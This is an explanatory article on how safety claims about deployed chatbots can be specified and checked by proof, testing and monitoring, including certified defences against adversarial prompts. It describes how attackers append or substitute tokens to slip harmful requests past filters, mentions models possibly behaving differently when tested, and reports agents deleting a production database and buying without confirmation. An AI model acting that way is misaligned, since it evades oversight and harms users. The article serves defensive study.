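# Verifying the safety of deployed conversational AI: proof, testing and monitoring

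## What a safety claim must state before it can be checked

Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Companies use it for customer service and health information, and increasingly to carry out small tasks such as cancelling an order. Most current products use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. For a chatbot, the requirement is often a statement such as "the assistant reliably avoids harmful actions". The vendor claims that the chatbot meets it, and a buyer or regulator has to decide whether to believe the claim.

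Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it does not specify which actions count as harmful, who the users are, or how many exceptions "reliably" allows. Some of these gaps would exist for any product, while others come from the way a conversational system produces its replies.

### How a reply comes about

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the pick is a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token. Above zero, the same question can get a different answer each time.

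In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but they took longer to generate. This repeatability helps an operator investigate a failure, but it gives no assurance about how the model will answer the next user, who will word the question differently.

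Safety behaviour also varies between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed between runs for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Some of this variation is labelling noise, and the models are far smaller than those behind leading commercial products, so the percentages may not apply to those products. But in those products too, a prompt has a probability of producing a failure, and a single try samples it only once.

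The model's input also grows during a conversation. At each turn (one user message and the system's reply), the software typically passes the model the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, so an error in the second turn becomes part of the input to the ninth. Because risk accumulates over turns, a safety claim must specify whether its failure rate is per turn or per conversation.

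A safety claim should cover the whole conversational system, because a new instruction or a looser filter can change the failure rate while the model stays the same. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters. A conversational system is a language model together with its instructions, filters, tools and the software that runs it. A filter might scan each reply for unsafe text before the user sees it. Tools let the system act. The model writes a structured request, for example to order a refill for a given patient, and ordinary software executes it.

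### The parts of a claim

Take an invented case. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines and can order refills, and it handles a million conversations a month. The chain makes two claims:

- **Claim A:** the assistant never orders a refill without a verified identity and a valid prescription.
- **Claim B:** the assistant gives dangerous dosing advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations.

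Both are far better than "reliably avoids harmful actions". Claim B still needs work, beginning with the word "dangerous".

The definition of harm can greatly change how safe a system appears. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks built from real written consultations between doctors and specialists. Following the best system's recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, but it would have had a perfect score if the study had counted only bad recommendations. These were consultations between doctors, so the rates are weak evidence about a pharmacy's customers, but the pharmacy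 also has to decide whether to count omissions. Suppose a customer asks for the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen, and the reply gives the right figure without mentioning that many cold remedies contain the same drug. Claim B has to state whether that omission is a failure, and it would be sensible to count it as one.

Severity needs a threshold too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a formula from classical risk analysis:

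risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

They report the two factors separately and keep safety out of their overall reliability score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in systems that act on their own, where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. A claim about a failure rate can account for this by setting a severity level and counting every failure above it. For claim B, the level might be advice that could put a patient in hospital.

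A failure rate is the share of conversations in a given population that contain a failure, so it has no meaning unless the population is stated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes performance on the fixed questions of a test from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and they call for different calculations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because what a test measures depends jointly on the model, the way testers draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. If the pharmacy tests its assistant on tidy questions from a pharmacology exam, it learns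 the failure rate for those questions, not for the questions of its customers, who misspell drug names and ask on behalf of their mothers.

Safety against hostile users needs a separate claim. Hostile users search for wording that causes a failure instead of encountering one by chance, and they need to find it only once. A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of safety against them. Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability under natural variation and accidental faults but do not evaluate attacks, so their scores cannot support claims about hostile users. For the pharmacy, claim A has to hold against hostile users because somebody will try to order another person's opioids. Claim B mainly concerns patients who want a correct answer.

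A tolerated rate of one in 100,000, applied to a million conversations a month, allows an average of up to ten conversations with dangerous dosing advice each month, or 120 a year. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one month out of twelve. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often human pharmacists make the same mistakes and on what patients would do without the assistant. Other industries have had to state such limits. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

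The confidence level is separate from the failure rate, though people often confuse the two. Testers see only a sample of conversations, which can contain unusually few failures by chance. A 95% confidence bound comes from a method that gives a correct bound in 95% of repetitions. It does not mean that 95% of conversations are safe. Showing a lower failure rate, or the same rate with more confidence, requires testing more conversations.

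Finally, a claim holds for a particular version of the system over a particular period. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may silently replace a model with a new one under the same name, changing the outputs even if the customer has altered nothing. The pharmacy may also rewrite its instructions or update its drug database. Evidence about the system in March applies to the system in June only if someone has shown that the differences do not affect the claim.

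With the gaps filled, the two claims look like this:

| Part of the claim | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A refill order goes out without a verified identity or without a valid prescription | Dosing advice that could put a patient in hospital, including through a missing warning |
| Population | Every possible conversation | Conversations that customers actually hold with the assistant |
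| Users | Ordinary and hostile | Ordinary |
| Tolerated rate | Zero | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations |
| Confidence | Proof, under listed assumptions | 95% |
| Version and period | The named release, until any component changes | The named release, until any component or the mix of customers changes |

Such a table should be filled in before testing starts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can later claim from the results. The guidance is about capability tests, but the advice matters at least as much for safety, where a vendor who has seen the results has a strong incentive to narrow the definition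 of harm.

### Harm by action and harm by words

Claims A and B also differ in how the harm reaches someone. Some failures happen through a tool. Rabanser and colleagues describe two such failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

A chatbot can cause harm through its text alone, without using any tools. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but could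 not get the difference back from the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, including static pages and chatbot replies. The test was whether the company had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Rivers found that it had not. Rivers did not specify what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case addresses responsibility for a chatbot's words without establishing anything about language models in particular.

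The chatbot moved no money and changed no record, and Moffatt bought the tickets, so a rule about permitted actions would have had nothing to block. The reply would also have passed an automated check that each reply links to the official policy. Finding the error required comparing what the reply meant with what the policy allowed.

A refill order is much easier to check. Developers can make every order pass through one point in the software, as a request with named fields that a program can compare with the pharmacy's records. Claim A can therefore be written as a specification, an exact, machine-checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. Claim B has no such specification, because whether a dose is dangerous depends on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, and the conversation may never mention much of this. A grader (a person or another model) therefore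 has to judge each reply.

An exact specification can still be the wrong one. Claim A would still hold if the assistant used a valid prescription to order a refill the patient never asked for, or if it told a diabetic patient that insulin was on its way when no order existed. No proof about claim A would reveal either failure. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification meets people's needs.

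### Three kinds of evidence

A proof can support a claim about every input in a specified set. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) says that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, gives a 100% guarantee on stated assumptions, but that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Claim A suits this kind of evidence because the proof can be about the software that releases orders, whatever text the model produces. The guarantee still depends heavily on the assumptions. If a thief can pass the identity check with a stolen phone, or if there is a second route into the ordering system, the proof remains correct but does not make the pharmacy's system safe.

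Testing supports claims of the form "at most this rate in this population", at a stated confidence, so it suits claim B. Kaur argues that such an inference needs a sample large enough to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent real use, and a pass that reflects more than success on those particular items. The last requirement is in doubt if a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

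Monitoring can support a claim that something happened in use. It observes real users and the deployed system, so nobody has to guess what customers will ask. But it records only what somebody notices, usually after the harm. In February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" when Moffatt sent in a screenshot. A patient who takes a wrong dose and feels ill may never link the illness to the dose. Monitoring methods are also immature. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

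A single refill order without a valid prescription, whether found in a test or in the pharmacy's records, refutes claim A. Claim B tolerates a certain rate of dangerous dosing advice, so one instance does not refute it. Even eleven in a single month would not, because a system running exactly at the tolerated rate would produce eleven or more in about four months out of ten.

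## Trying to prove the model itself safe

A proof about the language model would cover conversations that nobody has had yet, which no sample of conversations can do. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) stay fixed after training. Researchers were proving properties of neural networks years before chatbots became popular, but their methods work best on small networks with requirements that engineers can write as inequalities. The pharmacy's assistant runs on a large network, and nobody knows how to write "dangerous dosing advice" as an inequality over anything the network computes.

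### Searching for a counterexample

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that every output must have. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers search for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output lacks the property. If the verifier finds one, the developer has a concrete failure to study. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

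Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. They take an image the network labels correctly, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and try to prove the label stays the same. There are far too many altered images to test one at a time, so the verifier has to analyze them all together.

The cheapest way is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example, in which two inputs can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

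- y1 = x1 + x2, so y1 lies in [−2, 2]
- y2 = x1 − x2, so y2 also lies in [−2, 2]
- z = y1 + y2

Adding the two ranges puts z in [−4, 4]. But x2 cancels out, so z equals 2 × x1 and lies in [−2, 2]. The range method doubles the width because it treats y1 and y2 as independent, when in fact y1 reaches 2 only if both inputs are 1, and then y2 is 0. If an engineer needed to prove that z never exceeds 3, the verifier would return "unknown" even though the statement is true. It would still be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

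Looseness in the bounds compounds as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain ranges for some intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

A widely used method called CROWN avoids much of this by carrying formulas in the original inputs. In the example it keeps y1 as x1 + x2 and y2 as x1 − x2, adds them to get 2 × x1, and finds the exact range. Real networks also contain steps that are not linear. A common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. No single straight line matches it if x can have either sign, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. For x between a negative number l and a positive number u:

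λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1

Every bound that follows from these lines is valid, though it may be loose. Take f(x) = x − 2 × ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. This function equals −|x|, so it never rises above 0. Suppose the verifier has to prove that f(x) stays below 0.5. With λ = 0, the lines give only the bound f(x) ≤ x, which allows values up to 1.

Branch and bound handles such cases by splitting them. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) = x, so f(x) = −x, which is at most 0. When x < 0, ReLU(x) = 0, so f(x) = x, which is below 0. The property therefore holds over the whole range. A better slope can sometimes make the split unnecessary. With λ = 1/2, the lines give f(x) ≤ 0 directly, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for such slopes automatically.

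### The price of an exact answer

Splitting eventually settles every question about a ReLU network, because the network becomes linear once each ReLU is fixed as "on" or "off". But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of these settings, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly for every network. Such an algorithm would also quickly solve many other famously hard problems.

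The same researchers then proved useful properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which consists of 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. For example, they proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their solver postpones splitting a ReLU until the search requires it, and many ReLUs never need a split. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

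The problem was well suited to proof because the networks were small and their inputs were physical quantities such as speed and course, so engineers could define "far enough away" with a few inequalities. They have no similar way to define a customer's question about blood-pressure tablets.

### What verifiers have managed on transformers

Current language models are transformers, and their central step is harder to bound than a ReLU. In this step, attention, the network computes a score for each token it can look at and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The conversion uses the softmax function:

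weight of token j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Every score affects every weight, so a loose bound on one score loosens the bounds on all the weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. When a verifier knows only a separate range for each score, the worst case always has every score at one end of its range. After sorting, the verifier needs to check only K + 1 combinations for K tokens, instead of 2^K.

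They tried this on small image transformers with pixel changes of up to 0.03. For a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly labelled images with a robustness proof rose from 20% to 78%. For a model that handles all ten digits, which is still an easy task for a neural network, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Some results now exist for text models, the largest for versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 124-million-parameter version from input to next token. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and their analysis allowed each number to shift by up to 0.002. By their calibration, that is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the original message is the only allowed input that a user could type.

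Within this tiny neighbourhood, the method confirmed for 45 of 50 inputs that the most probable next token remains more probable than the 19 closest alternatives. For 20 of the 50, it confirmed that the token remains more probable than every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000. These results are not strict proofs, because the bounds across several layers include an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. A search for counterexamples found none, which is encouraging but is a test result. For the 355-million-parameter version, Zhang and colleagues report only an internal property of one layer, namely which token an attention head weights most. They certified it in 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample.

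A "certificate" for a larger model is not always a proof. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issued certificates for models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Each one records that a re-implemented part of the model gave nearly the same output as the original on a saved set of prompts. In one GPT-2 run, the set contained two prompts. Andric calls the certificates empirical summaries, not formal proofs, but a buyer who saw only the word "certified" could mistake them for proofs.

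Memory is one obstacle to going further. Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of an image classifier with about 95 MB of weights, and the calculation used more than 4 GB of memory. A full branch-and-bound search on a network with 1.5 MB of weights used about 1.5 GB, because the verifier stores adjustable slopes for every ReLU in every case it is considering. They also ran the search on a transformer with only about 75,000 parameters. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many as the smaller GPT-2.

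Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that guarantees at the scale of large language models cover software wrapped around the model (which can, for instance, certify limited edits to a prompt), averages over a distribution of prompts, or the actions that a monitor allows. None of these guarantees covers the worst case of the model's own computation.

Faster computers and tighter bounds may narrow the gap in size, but robustness would still not be the right property for the pharmacy. A robustness proof shows only that small changes to a question leave the answer unchanged, which can be true even when the answer is a dangerous dose.

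### No formula over tokens can define a dangerous dose

Suppose a customer asks how much acetaminophen to take, and the assistant replies "two tablets every four hours". That comes to 3,900 mg a day with 325 mg tablets, just under the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg, but 6,000 mg with 500 mg tablets. If the customer never mentions the strength, the conversation contains the same tokens whether the dose is within the limit or an overdose.

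Any formula over the tokens must give the same result for both conversations, so no such formula can separate dangerous advice from safe advice. A longer formula or a faster verifier would not help, because the difference depends on which medicines the customer has at home, and the tokens don't contain that information.

The pharmacy could choose a cautious formula that rejects both conversations, such as one that forbids the assistant to state any dose. This is easy to check, but it makes the assistant much less useful, and Wu and colleagues found that withholding advice can also lead to severe harm. A better cautious rule would require the assistant to ask for the tablet strength before stating a dose. That would remove this ambiguity but leave those about age, liver disease and other medicines.

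Another option is a proxy, such as a rule that every reply about doses must include a warning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out the usual weakness of proxies, which is that they can track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once developers optimise a system to satisfy them. For example, an assistant trained to include the warning could include it and still give the wrong dose.

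Developers could also train a second network to recognise dangerous advice and use its classifications as the specification. A proof would then show that the assistant never writes anything the second network flags. The proof would not detect that network's mistakes, so someone would have to estimate those by testing.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss almost the same case, a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. One alternative they consider is to forbid advice that the model itself "believes" to be harmful. This would require reliably reading a network's beliefs, which they regard as difficult. The rule would also miss the most ordinary kind of failure, in which the model has the dose wrong and so does not represent the advice as harmful.

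Softmax also produces the model's probabilities for the next token, and mathematically it never gives a probability of exactly zero. A model that samples from all its tokens therefore has some chance, however small, of writing any sentence, so nobody can prove that it will never write a particular one. A verifier could at best bound the probability, unless other software removes unlikely tokens before sampling.

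### Two impossibility theorems

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues for a version of the claim that proof is impossible in principle. According to its two theorems, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable over an open-ended set of inputs. A sound verifier certifies no unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

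One theorem, about computation, relies on the NP-completeness result from *Reluplex* for ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem (1953) for architectures that can run any computer program. Rice showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The safety question is therefore undecidable for those architectures, even with unlimited computing time.

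Deployed language models fall outside the undecidable case, as Agarwal acknowledges. They accept a limited amount of text and compute with limited precision, so they have a finite number of possible inputs. In principle a computer could try every one, but the number grows exponentially with input length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) stresses. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens. A sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. Bound propagation avoids this particular limit because it handles whole sets of inputs at once.

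NP-completeness does apply to finite networks, but it concerns algorithms that must work for every network. The pharmacy needs a proof for only one model, and it can choose which. Researchers proved properties of the aircraft networks even though these had up to 2 × 10^90 cases in theory. That is no reason to expect a given language model to be easy to verify, but the theorem alone cannot show whether it can be verified.

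The other theorem is about evidence. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ. The system counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values. A verifier that tries n inputs always leaves a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the line between safe and unsafe could fall inside that gap. If the verifier cannot tell the two systems apart, it must reject both to stay sound, which makes it incomplete because one of them is safe.

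This reasoning is correct for a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A verifier that can read the system's parameters can settle the example by comparing θ with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and very fast. Agarwal states the theorem for every tractable verifier, but the proof assumes that queries are the verifier's only source of information. The theorem therefore applies to an outside buyer who reaches the assistant through a chat window, but not to a developer who holds the weights.

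Agarwal also tested range propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The aim was to prove that the output stays at or above 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The method proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal interprets the failure on larger boxes as the gap that the theorem predicts.

There are simpler explanations. Range propagation is loose, as the example with z showed. The network was also correct on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may be false in part of the region. An exact method could determine whether the property holds, because 32 ReLUs divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 529 pieces (1 + 32 + 32 × 31 / 2). The network is linear on each piece, so a laptop could check them all.

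The theorems are more useful for deciding what to require of vendors than for judging whether proof can work. Agarwal asks anyone making a safety claim to state which of the three qualities it gives up, which inputs it covers and what falls outside it. For example, a vendor who reports a good score on a safety benchmark has used a method that is tractable but not sound.

### Putting the world into the proof

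Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm depends on facts outside the text and propose to include those facts in the proof, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the effects the world model predicts are acceptable, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they are not.

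This would solve the problem of the two tablet strengths if the world model included the tablets. One of their examples is an AI system that gives diagnoses and medical advice. Its world model would describe human physiology, disease and environmental factors. For claim B, the model would have to predict whether a given patient would follow the advice in a given reply and whether they would end up in hospital, and nobody has a model that can do this.

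The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide. Suppose the pharmacy runs a standard set of test questions and has another language model grade the replies against written rules. This approach would rate about level 2 of 7 for its specification and level 2 of 10 for its verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes several objections to the programme. One is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and the results on GPT-2 so far support this. Another is that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. Hatfield-Dodds considers conclusions that ignore this rounding irrelevant.

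The Thinking Machines experiment showed that rounding changes what language models write. The criticism also applies to current research, since Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, while most of their experiments used rounded arithmetic. But they also describe a calculation that keeps track of rounding, so this gap looks like an engineering problem, and it is much less serious than the gap in size.

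The most important objection to claim B concerns the world model. Hatfield-Dodds argues that relying on a world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that it matches reality closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the proof can allow for errors in the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

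Under this formula, keeping the failure probability of a 20-turn conversation with the pharmacy's assistant below 1 in 100,000 requires ε to be below about 1 in 2 million. Establishing this would require comparing the world model with real patients over about 2 million turns, or 100,000 conversations. Measuring the assistant's failure rate directly would take about as much evidence. The effort could still be worthwhile if the same world model could be used for many assistants, or many versions of one.

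Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Even if this is true of such systems, it does not help the pharmacy, whose assistant can harm a patient just by giving a wrong answer. They also note that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when experts can inspect the assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing the threats and examining each one directly.

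Even an excellent world model would lack facts about the individual case. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that, without data about human cells, a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic. Likewise, the pharmacy knows only what the customer mentions. A regulator who reaches the assistant over the internet cannot tell from the conversation whether the system answering is the one the proof covers, so the regulator would also need access to the provider's machines.

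Some of the disagreement is about which properties people want to prove. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, on the grounds that biologists do not understand much of the DNA that humans already carry. Dalrymple and colleagues give a narrower example, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list, and nobody has to predict what an unknown sequence does in the body. Claims A and B differ in much the same way, since only claim B requires a prediction about a patient.

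Supporters of verification conclude from this that systems should be designed so that proofs are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing neural networks in key places with ordinary software, which AI could write and verifiers could check. They also recommend specifying how the whole system should behave when nobody can specify how a part should. For example, no one has a formula for recognising a pedestrian, but engineers can state that a car must not hit one.

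The pharmacy could apply this to doses. A program would look up the maximum for the drug, the tablet strength and the patient's age and insert it into the reply, so the assistant would not compose the figure itself. A proof about that program could guarantee that the figure matches the database, just as a proof about the ordering software can support claim A.

Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools of this kind but doubts that hand-specified software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. In the pharmacy, that includes working out which medicine a customer means by "the little white ones" and noticing that the customer mentioned dialysis three messages earlier. If the model gets either wrong, the program will look up the wrong entry and insert the wrong figure, even though it is working as specified.

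## Certificates against altered prompts and over several turns

Many conversational systems run a safety filter, a program that labels each message harmful or safe before the language model answers. Two labels are much easier to reason about than free text, and researchers have used this to build certificates, which are proved bounds on behaviour that hold for a stated set of inputs or with a stated probability. Most of these certificates address a known weakness. A filter or model that rejects a harmful request may accept the same request after somebody adds or changes a few tokens.

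### Deleting what an attacker may have added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed one of the earliest of these certificates, called erase-and-check. In its simplest form, it assumes that an attacker takes a harmful request and adds at most d tokens to the end. The software then does the following:

1. It runs the filter on the message as received.
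2. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last d, and runs the filter on each remainder.
3. It rejects the message if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose d is 20 and the attacker has added seven tokens. The version with seven tokens deleted is the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must reject the altered message, whatever the seven tokens are. This guarantee doesn't require testing every possible addition, of which there are about 8 × 10^32 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

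The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a message of 40 tokens and d = 20, additions at the end require 21 runs. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere, the software has to try deleting every block of up to 20 tokens, which takes 611 runs. If the attacker may scatter 20 tokens through the message, the check takes about 600 billion runs. Even with a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per message when they allowed for six scattered tokens.

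Every extra run also adds another chance of a false alarm. When checking for text added at the end of a prompt, the method still labelled about 97% of harmless test prompts correctly, but its accuracy might be lower on questions from a pharmacy's customers. A customer could write, "How many of these would be an overdose? I have a toddler and want to know when to call for help." Deleting the second sentence leaves a question that a filter could reasonably flag.

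Erase-and-check protects against altered versions of a harmful request only if the filter flags the original. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certified detection rate is 92%. A smaller filter, trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.5% on similar requests, at 95% confidence. Requests of a different kind could be harder to detect. For example, an attempt to order another person's opioids may look just like an ordinary refill request.

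### Random changes and majority votes

Erase-and-check covers only additions. Its certificate does not apply if an attacker replaces a word of the original request, because deleting text cannot restore the old word. Randomized smoothing can cover replacements. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. For images, it usually adds a small random number to each pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this does not work for text, which consists of separate tokens. Text methods therefore mask or replace tokens or characters at random.

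Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive certificates for harmful-message detectors that use such changes. In one version, the software masks each token with probability β and measures the share of masked copies that the detector flags. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks cover all d replacements, and the copy looks the same as a masked copy of the original. The detector can behave differently only in the remaining cases, so:

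share flagged after the change ≥ share flagged before − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the detector flags every masked copy of the original message, and the system rejects any message with at least half its copies flagged. Masking 90% of the tokens then protects against up to six replacements, because about 53% of the copies (0.9^6) mask all six. But the detector has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens. Masking only half the tokens gives the detector more text but protects against only one replacement.

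The measured certificates are small too. With random replacement instead of masking, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token substitutions. A detector based on Llama 3 reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee more from only the share of altered copies that the detector flags for the original message. Larger certificates would need more information about how the detector works.

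*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the language model's replies. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, collects a reply to each, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful. It then returns a reply from the majority. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of the attacker's added characters have changed.

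Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models and found that it rarely holds. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters, and one fitted curve levelled off at about 1.3%. So they assume instead that an attack survives such changes with probability at most ε, which they estimate from the fitted curve.

This is more realistic, but the formula for the vote needs an ε that holds for each attack, and the curve gives only an average over many attacks. In the worked example, ε is 5% and the software uses ten copies, so the formula gives a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000. But an average of 5% could also mean that one attack in 20 survives every change and the other 19 never do. Voting would not stop that attack, however many copies the software made, and the failure rate would be 1 in 20.

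SmoothLLM has a more basic problem for a pharmacy, because the customer receives a reply to an altered copy of the question. A random change could turn "5 mg" into "8 mg". *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that character changes protect against some attacks but make ordinary replies worse, and proposes rewriting the prompt in ways that keep its meaning. Someone would then have to show that the rewrites keep the meaning.

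### Small edits and the same meaning

The certificates above measure distance in tokens or characters, which is a poor guide to meaning. "What's the most Tylenol I can have in a day?" and "State the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen" are the same request but share almost no words. Adding one zero to "5 mg" multiplies the dose by ten.

In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language classifiers. Their system converts each sentence into an embedding, here a single list of numbers, and a small neural network classifies the embedding. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every point in a region around a known sentence's embedding. In one task, the network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose this. "Are you a Robot?" and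 "Am I speaking with a person?" both ask this, but a region around the first question's embedding may not contain the second's.

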